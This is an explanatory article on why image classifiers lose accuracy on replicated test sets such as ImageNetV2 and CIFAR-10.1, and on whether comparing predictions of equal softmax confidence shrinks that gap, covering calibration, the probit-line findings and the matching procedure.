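# Does the accuracy drop of image classifiers on new test sets shrink when model confidence is taken into account?

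## What is being compared, and what is a model's confidence?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "suspension bridge". Researchers judge classifiers mainly by accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly. For more than a decade they have measured it on the same few image collections, especially ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. Every classifier's accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new images.

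The researchers in this debate accept the raw accuracy figures but disagree about whether they overstate the loss. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers do poorly on images slightly harder than those in the original test sets. Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-assessing accuracy degradation*, object that comparing accuracies alone ignores the model's confidence, the probability it attaches to each label. This confidence tends to be lower on the new images. When the 2025 study compared only predictions of nearly equal confidence, the accuracy gap shrank by half to two thirds, and the researchers inferred that the classifiers degrade less than earlier work had reported.

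### Accuracy on unseen images

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) defines standard image classification as assigning each image one label from a fixed set of categories. Such a classifier cannot return "none of these" or "two of these". If a picture shows something outside the set, the classifier still returns a label from the set.

Nearly all the classifiers considered here are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm adjusts these values until the network's labels agree with the labels that people gave to a large set of training images. A big network can match almost all of those labels, so a high score on the training images is little evidence of accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore set aside a separate test set and use the error rate on it to estimate the error rate over every image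 the same source might supply. This estimate is sound as long as the test images are drawn at random from the source and played no part in building the classifier. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way, so chance in drawing the images is far too small an effect to explain the accuracy losses on ImageNet.

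Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label matches the dataset's label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the dataset's label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring labels. The annual competition built on ImageNet allowed five answers because the dataset records only one kind of object per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture doesn't show which of the two the label names.

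The size of any drop depends on the measure. The best ImageNet classifier that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 83% to 72% in top-1 accuracy, but only from 96% to 90% in top-5. Top-1 has since become the usual measure (Volkov and colleagues call it the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition), and people debating the new test sets mostly cite top-1 figures.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and their replicas

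The full ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million images, but the benchmark usually called ImageNet is a much smaller selection, which Russakovsky and colleagues describe. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers found candidate pictures by searching for class names, synonyms and translations on Flickr and other search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture showed its class.

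They also withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images, and most researchers began reporting accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead. These validation images are the original test set in this dispute, and Anzaku and colleagues call them ImageNetV1.

The benchmark is old but still in use. Volkov and colleagues measured accuracy against its original labels, leaving out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. EVA-02, a network trained for this task, scored 91.33%, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, scored 72.54%. The researchers also relabelled the whole validation set, and judged that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had more than one valid label.

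CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

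Recht and colleagues built two new test sets: ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images, and CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000. Both are replication test sets, meant to resemble the originals in everything except the particular images. Any unintended systematic difference between the new and original sets is a distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural when the new test set consists only of unmodified images, and synthetic when someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for instance with noise, blur, simulated fog or small pixel changes computed to make a classifier fail. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are natural shifts. ImageNet-A also counts as natural, although its creators kept only photographs that one particular network had misclassified,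 because the definition depends on whether the images were modified and not on how impartially they were selected.

The distinction between synthetic and natural shifts matters because robustness to synthetic shifts often brings little or no robustness to natural ones, as Taori and colleagues found when they evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For example, a classifier that stays accurate on images with artificial fog may be no more accurate than other classifiers on new, unaltered photographs.

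### From scores to confidence

For every class on the list, the network computes a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A standard formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and the model's confidence is that probability, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use "confidence" in this sense in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, as do Anzaku and colleagues.

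For example, a classifier with three classes might give a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11.

| Class | Score | Probability | Probability if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.665. If the picture shows a dog, this counts as an error in the accuracy score, just as it would at a confidence of 0.4 or 0.99. Anzaku and colleagues want the evaluation to include confidence as well.

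Confidence needs to be interpreted with care because two classifiers can make identical predictions while differing widely in confidence. The last column shows the effect of doubling every score. Doubling does not change the order of the classes, so the label on every image and the accuracy stay the same, but the confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

Softmax confidence carries some information about errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a simple score for telling wrong predictions from right ones. But they also reported the average confidence of the wrong predictions to show that confidence is misleading on its own. Ranking predictions by confidence can be useful even where a confidence of 0.867 does not mean an 86.7% chance of being right.

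### Calibration

Whether it does correspond is a matter of calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, Guo and colleagues write, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

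A single image can't show whether a classifier is well calibrated, since each prediction is either right or wrong. Researchers instead sort the predictions on a test set into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against confidence. This plot is called a calibration curve or, in many papers, a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated classifier's curve follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the choice of bins affects the measurement. The measurement is also less reliable when the test set is small.

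The following figures are again invented. One classifier labels two test sets, A and B, of 1,000 images each.

| Confidence range | Average confidence | Accuracy in this range | Images in A | Images in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.50 | 45% | 200 | 400 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 60% | 200 | 250 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.95 | 88% | 600 | 350 |

The classifier is overconfident in all three ranges, by 5, 10 and 7 percentage points. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each range, is 7.2 points for set A. This is the expected calibration error, the most popular single-number summary of calibration.

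Sets A and B have the same calibration curve because accuracy within each confidence range is the same on both. Overall accuracy is 73.8% on A but 63.8% on B, and this ten-point difference comes entirely from B's larger share of low-confidence predictions. The curve alone does not show the difference because it leaves out how many predictions fall in each range.

Accuracy can also drop while confidence stays the same. If B had the same mix of confidence as A, but only 75% of its most confident predictions were correct, overall accuracy would fall to 66%. A comparison at equal confidence would find no gap in the first case and a clear gap in the second. Real test sets can combine the two patterns, and much of the dispute is about how much of the drop on the new images each one explains.

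Real networks are often some way off the diagonal. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but much too confident. Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss that training minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the three-class example, if the picture does show a cat, doubling the scores cuts this loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the predicted label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

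That finding dates from 2017 and fits some later models better than others. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. They also note that most studies of calibration under shift have used synthetic changes to images, which may be a poor guide to natural changes.

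### Points and percentages

Both sides of the dispute write differences in accuracy with a percent sign, which can be read as either percentage points (the difference between two percentages) or a percentage reduction (the change as a share of the starting value).

One network that Anzaku and colleagues examined, a BEiT model, scored 88.57% on the original ImageNet test set and 80.58% on ImageNetV2. The raw gap, the difference in accuracy over all images, is 7.99 percentage points. The same result can also be correctly described as a 9% fall in accuracy relative to the original score, or as a 70% rise in the error rate, from 11.43% to 19.42%, though the three descriptions give very different impressions of its size.

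For the same network, the matched gap is 2.58 points. This is the accuracy difference that remains between predictions of nearly equal confidence, and it is 5.41 points, or 68%, smaller than the original gap. Anzaku and colleagues report their headline results as an average percentage reduction over many models. A percentage reduction alone doesn't show how large the remaining gap is. For example, a 60% reduction shrinks a 15-point gap to 6 points and a 3-point gap to 1.2 points.

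## How much accuracy did classifiers lose on the new test sets?

In the first replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested 30 classifiers on about 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and found that all of them lost accuracy. Their 2019 paper, the source of the figures people now quote, added a few more classifiers and repeated the test on ImageNet.

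### Building CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers typed roughly 75,000 nouns into several internet search engines and filed the pictures they found under those nouns. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in that collection, so Recht and colleagues could look up its noun. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would have differed from the original simply because it had a different mix of airplanes. To avoid such differences, the researchers took the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and kept their proportions in the new set.

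One author then took the role of the students paid to label images for CIFAR-10. This author followed the original instruction sheet, looked at existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword, and picked about 9,000 candidates. A second author, in the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, threw out unclear pictures. They drew 2,000 of the remaining images at random in the right proportions, and removed near-duplicates of each other and of any CIFAR-10 image. They kept the set small partly because some keywords had few good pictures left, so a larger set would have included doubtful ones. They ran no classifier on the images until they had finished collecting them.

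### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues collected new images only from the photo-sharing site Flickr, because almost all of the original ImageNet test set came from there, while the training images came from several search engines. They searched for the names and synonyms of the 1,000 classes, starting with photographs from the year after the final ImageNet release of July 2012 and adding a second year where a class had too few. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a classifier trained on ImageNet and would then favor pictures that such classifiers recognize. The searches returned 208,145 candidate images.

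Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw these candidates in grids of 48 images with the definition of a class, and selected the images that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers also hid images from the original test set in every grid, so the same workers produced selection frequencies for both old and new images.

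Selection frequencies vary a lot between classes. Pictures of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while many workers thought the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, referred to fingernails. The researchers therefore sorted each class's original images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images for the class in the same proportions. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original images.

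Last, the researchers looked through every image themselves and replaced mislabeled ones, near-duplicates and odd batches over 33 rounds. At one stage, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. This review made the accuracy drop smaller, though hand-picking images could have unintentionally made the set harder. The researchers had saved every intermediate version, and when they later ran a ResNet (a widely used type of neural network) on all of them, its accuracy rose by about four points over the course of the review.

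### The losses

Recht and colleagues ran 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. Most are neural networks from the preceding decade. A few use older methods, either random features (a single layer of randomly chosen filters) or Fisher vectors (a statistical summary of hand-designed image features). The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Raw gap (points) |
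|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 [98.1 to 98.6] | 95.5 [94.5 to 96.4] | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 [95.5 to 96.3] | 89.7 [88.3 to 91.0] | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 [93.0 to 93.9] | 85.2 [83.5 to 86.7] | 8.3 |
| Random features (weakest version) | 83.3 [82.6 to 84.0] | 67.9 [65.9 to 70.0] | 15.4 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 [82.5 to 83.2] | 72.2 [71.3 to 73.1] | 10.7 |
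| ResNet-152 | 78.3 [77.9 to 78.7] | 67.0 [66.1 to 67.9] | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 [56.1 to 57.0] | 44.0 [43.0 to 45.0] | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (best version) | 35.1 [34.7 to 35.5] | 24.1 [23.2 to 24.9] | 11.0 |

The intervals for old and new accuracy do not overlap for any of these classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers lost between 2.9 and 15.4 points. On ImageNet, the neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points, which the paper's summary rounds to 11 to 14. The three Fisher-vector classifiers, which started with far lower accuracy, lost between 6.2 and 11.0. The best network's top-5 accuracy on the new images was 90%. Recht and colleagues compare this with the winners of past ImageNet competitions, which reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. By that comparison, the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

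The best CIFAR-10 classifiers lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy on the new test set, but their error rates grew by the largest factor. PyramidNet's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the weakest random-features classifier slightly less than doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%. Recht and colleagues noted this pattern in 2018.

### Three possible sources of the gap

Suppose $S$ is the original test set and $S'$ the new one. Behind each stands a much larger population, $D$ or $D'$, of all the labeled images that the same collection procedure could have produced. If $L$ is a classifier's error rate, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test sets as follows:

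$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The equation holds because the intermediate terms cancel, and it is useful because each bracket has a different cause. The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling error, which comes from the random choice of new images. It is too small to explain the accuracy drops on ImageNetV2, and even on the smaller CIFAR-10.1 the 95% interval is only about ±1.2 percentage points.

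The term $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap. For years, researchers tested designs on the same images and kept the ones that scored well. Some of those designs may have scored well partly because they happened to fit these particular images, which would make their published accuracy too high. This is called adaptive overfitting, and before 2018 it seemed the likely explanation for any drop in accuracy on a new test set.

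If adaptive overfitting were severe, it should be worst in the latest models, since they come at the end of the longest series of trials. They would keep gaining on the old images and gain little or nothing on new ones. Recht and colleagues found nothing of the kind. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed: on CIFAR-10 none moved by more than four places out of 34, and on ImageNet none by more than five out of 67. Straight lines summarize the relation between old and new accuracy well:

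$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test set brought more than one point on the new one. On the CIFAR-10 line, the gap is 8.2 points for a ResNet-110 at 93.5% and 5.8 points for a classifier at 97%. Overfitting would instead widen the gap as scores rise.

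Cross-validation also suggests that the drop didn't come from years of tuning models to the original test set. The researchers swapped the original test images for an equally sized batch of training images, retrained the network on everything else, and tested it on that batch. If tuning had inflated scores on the original test images, scores on the held-out batch should be lower. A ResNet-50 scored between 92.55% and 92.62% (top-5) on five such batches, against 92.5% on the original test set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The check isn't conclusive, because model designers also tune for high training accuracy, so the training images may have shaped their designs too.

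Recht and colleagues concede that adaptive overfitting might still have inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Ruling this out would require test images that the original teams had drawn at random from their own collection and then withheld, but neither team had kept any.

The remaining term, $L_D - L_{D'}$, is the distribution gap, which comes from systematic differences between the kinds of image that the two procedures yield. Recht and colleagues consider it the main cause of the accuracy drop, largely by elimination. They also looked for specific differences on CIFAR-10 and found only small ones. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images are near-duplicates of training images, and classifiers get almost all of these right. Without them, a network with 93% accuracy would score about 92.4%, which accounts for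 0.6 points of a gap of more than 8. Ships make up 8% of CIFAR-10.1 instead of 10%, and correcting this raised the weaker classifiers' accuracy by about 0.3 points. Retuning the training settings of one network raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%.

### The line between old and new accuracy

A straight line can't describe the relationship at every accuracy, since the ImageNet line predicts a negative accuracy on the new test set for any classifier that scores below 18% on the original. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by first applying the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a much larger change on the probit scale than going from 50% to 51%.

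They also offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Averaging over all images gives the accuracy

$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

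On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill on both test sets, so the two accuracies are linear functions of each other. If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale. The authors stress that they do not mean this as the true explanation.

A nearly constant shift on the probit scale fits the CIFAR-10 figures well, even though the raw losses differ by a factor of five. PyramidNet lost 2.9 points, a shift of 0.45; ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points, a shift of 0.47; and the weakest classifier lost 15.4 points, a shift of 0.50. Most of the apparent robustness of the best CIFAR-10 classifiers therefore comes from their accuracy being close to 100%, where a given increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points.

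This somewhat weakens the argument from the slopes, because a uniformly harder test set produces a slope above 1 among accurate classifiers whether or not there is also some overfitting. On ImageNet the shift grows slightly with accuracy, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet, which could reflect mild overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images. The stronger evidence against overfitting is that accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images between AlexNet and PNASNet, and by 28.2 points on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their designs to the old test set, the gain on the new images would be much smaller.

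The pattern extends beyond these two replications. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. On the probit scale, a straight line accounts for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.6% on ImageNetV2. Old methods such as nearest neighbors, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images, nearly always fall on the same line as neural networks. So do networks stopped early in training or trained on as little as 1% of the data.

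The line is tight only for some kinds of shift, and replication test sets are among the clearest cases. For CIFAR-10 images with random pixel noise, the line accounts for only 44% of the variance. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

The line is useful to anyone choosing between classifiers, since the old test sets still rank them correctly, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to make classifiers more robust. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) points out that a classifier robust to the shift would have to lie off the line, and few do. Recht and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand malicious pixel changes landed almost exactly on it. In the survey by Taori and colleagues,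 most techniques brought no robustness to natural shifts, and the main exception was training on larger and more diverse data.

### Three versions of ImageNetV2

The drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet depends heavily on how many workers had to agree on an image before it was included. The ImageNet team never published its own threshold, and the Mechanical Turk workforce it used from 2010 to 2012 could not be rehired in 2018. Recht and colleagues therefore drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool of candidates. MatchedFrequency, the set described above, imitates the selection frequencies of the original images. Threshold0.7 contains images that at least 70% of workers selected. TopImages contains the ten most often selected images in each class.

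| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) | PNASNet-large, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | – | – | 82.9% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 72.2% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 80.2% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 83.9% |

All three sets went through the same manual check for wrong labels, and in each set workers selected the average image more than 70% of the time. Yet average accuracy is 14 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on TopImages, a gap about as large as the accuracy range among all the neural networks in the study that are more accurate than AlexNet and its close equivalents. The networks did slightly better on TopImages than on the old images, even though the TopImages pictures were as new to them as those in the other two sets, so newness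 alone does not make classifiers lose accuracy.

Recht and colleagues treat MatchedFrequency as the main result because its average selection frequency is closest to that of the original test set. Across the three new sets, accuracy rises with selection frequency. The original test set has the lowest selection frequency of the four, so by this pattern it should be the hardest, but classifiers are almost as accurate on it as on TopImages.

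Even among images in the same band of selection frequency, classifiers were less accurate on the new images than on the old ones, by 5 to 10 percentage points in the highest and lowest bands and by about 20 in the middle. Either something other than selection frequency makes the new images harder, or the measured frequencies don't mean the same thing for both sets. Other researchers found support for the second explanation when they measured the frequencies again and got lower ones for ImageNetV2 than for the original images.

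### Recent classifiers

*Understanding the Behavior of DNNs on Replicated Datasets*, a July 2025 conference talk by Anzaku, Wang and colleagues, compared 350 trained networks on the original ImageNet test set and ImageNetV2. These were the 100 most accurate networks available and 250 chosen at random from a wide range of designs. All did worse on ImageNetV2, by 6 to 14 points. The largest drop was the same as in the 2019 paper, but the smallest had fallen from about 10 points to 6.

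For BEiT, at least, the smaller drop seems to reflect higher starting accuracy rather than greater robustness. BEiT lost 7.99 points on the new test set and ResNet-152 lost 11.3, but both shifted by 0.34 on the probit scale. BEiT is much more accurate on both test sets, and a classifier that starts closer to 100% would be expected to lose fewer points for the same probit shift.

### Harder images or weaker classifiers

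We can't tell from the raw accuracy gap whether the new images are harder or the classifiers are worse at handling them. In the difficulty model, skill and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference $s - \mu$, so raising the average difficulty of the new images has the same effect on accuracy as lowering every classifier's skill on them by the same amount. Testing more classifiers of the same sort doesn't separate these two explanations.

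The two explanations call for different responses. If the new images are harder for any observer, for instance because the object is small or half hidden, then the classifiers have kept their ability and the test is harder. If the images are no harder but differ from the training images in some incidental way, the classifiers have learned something too narrow, and better training might fix this.

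In 2018, Recht and colleagues added about half of their new set to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, retrained a network, and tested it on the other half. If the new images had some peculiarity that a network could learn, this should have improved accuracy. Two runs gave 85.06% and 85.36%, against 84.9% without the extra images. The researchers took this as evidence that there is no large shift between the sets. The evidence is rather weak, because the extra images made up only 2% of the training data and, with about 1,000 test images, the 95% interval extends about two points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

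As a second check, Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Whatever lowers a ResNet's accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore hard for a ResNet to detect, at least with only 3,200 training examples. Nine graduate students also labeled the images that classifiers most often got wrong, and on average they did no worse on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues say this suggests that the new images are harder only for the trained models, but they call the study preliminary.

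For *Harder or Different?*, a 2020 workshop paper, Shangyun Lu, Bradley Nott and colleagues built another replication from Tiny Images, called CIFAR-10.2. They write in *CIFAR 10.2* that the dataset has 2,000 test images and 10,000 training images, so that others can both train and test classifiers on it.

Miller and colleagues used CIFAR-10.2 to test whether fitting to the CIFAR-10 training images was the only cause of the drop. They took networks trained on ImageNet, without any CIFAR-10 training images, and tested them on enlarged CIFAR images, restricting their answers to classes that correspond to the CIFAR-10 ones. If fitting to the training images were the only cause, these networks should score the same on the old and new test sets. Their accuracy was still lower on the new test set, but the gap was smaller than for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Miller and colleagues conclude that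 the drop comes partly from a bias acquired in training and partly from images that are harder for current methods, and they note that this agrees with Lu and colleagues' earlier findings.

One of their own results doesn't fit this reading well. They also tested two versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet, again without any CIFAR-10 training. If the reading were right, CLIP should have had the same reduced gap as the ImageNet networks, but it was only slightly above the line for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two models are weak evidence, but they suggest that avoiding the CIFAR-10 training images is not enough by itself to remove the bias, or that the ImageNet networks did well for some other reason. The experiment also doesn't measure how many of the lost points come from each cause, and it covered only CIFAR-10, where good classifiers lose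 less accuracy than on ImageNet.

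## How much of the drop remains when predictions of equal confidence are compared?

Anzaku and colleagues started from a plot of average confidence against accuracy for 286 ImageNet networks. Both were generally lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. They expected predictions of similar confidence to differ only slightly in accuracy between the two test sets, if a network's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and this relationship is the same on both.

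The researchers found that the drop shrinks by half to two thirds, but how to interpret this depends heavily on the images that the comparison leaves out. For the network they report in most detail, these images make up almost a quarter of ImageNetV2 and account for about half of the network's errors on it.

The method is adapted from medical and economic statistics. When researchers can't assign a treatment at random, they often pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one, so that differences in age or health don't distort the comparison. In propensity score matching, they pair patients by a single number, the estimated probability of receiving the treatment, instead of by each characteristic separately. Here the two test sets correspond to the two groups of patients, and confidence corresponds to the propensity score. One difference is that confidence comes from the classifier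 being tested, not from the images themselves.

### The matching procedure

Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2022) first described the procedure in *A Principled Evaluation Protocol for Comparative Investigation of the Effectiveness of DNN* (deep neural networks), and the 2025 paper uses it almost unchanged. The procedure looks in the larger test set for matches to the images in the smaller one.

1. Run the classifier on both test sets. For each image, record the dataset's label $y$, the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and the confidence $\hat{p}$.
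2. Take an image $i$ from the smaller set and collect every image $j$ still in the pool that has the same predicted label and nearly the same confidence:

$$\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}_j| \le \varepsilon.$$

3. If there are any such images, pick one at random, record the pair, and remove the partner from the pool so that no other image can use it.
4. If there are none, put image $i$ in the unmatched group.
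5. Repeat this for every image in the smaller set. Whatever remains in the pool at the end is unmatched too.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 in the 2025 paper. The researchers use the dataset's labels only after the pairing, to compute the accuracy of each group.

Suppose a classifier labels three images in the smaller set as frogs, with confidences of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.55, and five in the larger set, with confidences of 0.975, 0.968, 0.935, 0.90 and 0.71. The image at 0.97 has two possible matches within 0.01, at 0.975 and 0.968, and pairs with one of them at random. The image at 0.93 pairs with the one at 0.935. The image at 0.55 has no match within 0.01, so it stays unpaired, as do the three remaining images in the larger set.

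Matching splits each test set into matched and unmatched images. The two matched groups are always the same size, and the difference in accuracy between them is the matched gap. An image from the smaller set goes unmatched only when the procedure can't find it a partner, but most of the larger set goes unmatched because the smaller set has too few images to pair with it. With 50,000 original ImageNet images and 10,000 new ones, at least 40,000 originals go unmatched. The 2022 preprint left out the unmatched images, while the 2025 paper also reports their accuracy.

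The researchers also tried a looser version, which ignores the predicted label and matches on confidence only. It could pair a "frog" prediction at 0.93 with a "truck" prediction at 0.935. The stricter version controls for differences between classes. A confidence of 0.8 might correspond to 85% accuracy for African elephants but only 60% for nails. If one test set produced more "nail" predictions, matching on confidence alone would then show an accuracy gap caused only by the mix of labels.

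Because the procedure picks partners at random and uses each one only once, two runs can produce different pairs. The researchers averaged ten runs per classifier and found negligible variation among them. They also tried tolerances of 0.005 and 0.05 and reached the same conclusions.

### Classifiers and test sets

For CIFAR-10, Anzaku and colleagues trained 278 classifiers themselves, varying the network design, the learning rate schedule, the random seed, the loss function, and how they cropped, flipped or blended the training images. The loss function strongly affects confidence, and one of those they used, the maximum mean calibration error loss, directly penalizes a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Because the loss functions varied, the CIFAR-10 results are unlikely to depend on one pattern of overconfidence.

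Training hundreds of ImageNet networks would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers used 286 published ones from PyTorch Image Models, a public software library. They compared the original ImageNet test set with ImageNetV2, and the CIFAR-10 test set with three others. As in earlier measurements, overall accuracy fell on every new test set. The matched gap was consistently smaller than the raw gap.

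| New test set | Images, as listed in the 2025 paper | Classifiers | Average reduction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 278 | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 10,000 | 278 | 51.30% |
| CINIC-10 | 90,000 | 278 | 57.06% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 286 | 64.05% |

These averages appear to refer to the stricter version, which matches on both label and confidence. The researchers don't state the average gaps in percentage points. If the average reduction applied to each model, about 4 points would remain for the ResNet-152 that lost 11.3 points on ImageNetV2, and about 3 for the ResNet-110 that lost 8.3 points on CIFAR-10.1.

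It isn't certain which images the researchers used for the CIFAR-10.2 figure. The paper lists 10,000 test images, but Lu and colleagues released only 2,000 for testing, so the comparison may have used their 10,000 training images. The size matters because the original CIFAR-10 test set also has 10,000 images. If both sets are the same size and a classifier has low confidence on more of the new images, there are too few low-confidence originals to match them all.

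Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) designed CINIC-10 to be harder than CIFAR-10, not to replicate it. They also wanted to test how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 handle ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, they combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 pictures from the full ImageNet collection, shrunk to match, and split the result equally into training, validation and test sets. The ImageNet pictures are noisier and often less neatly cropped, and the deer class includes some cows and goats.

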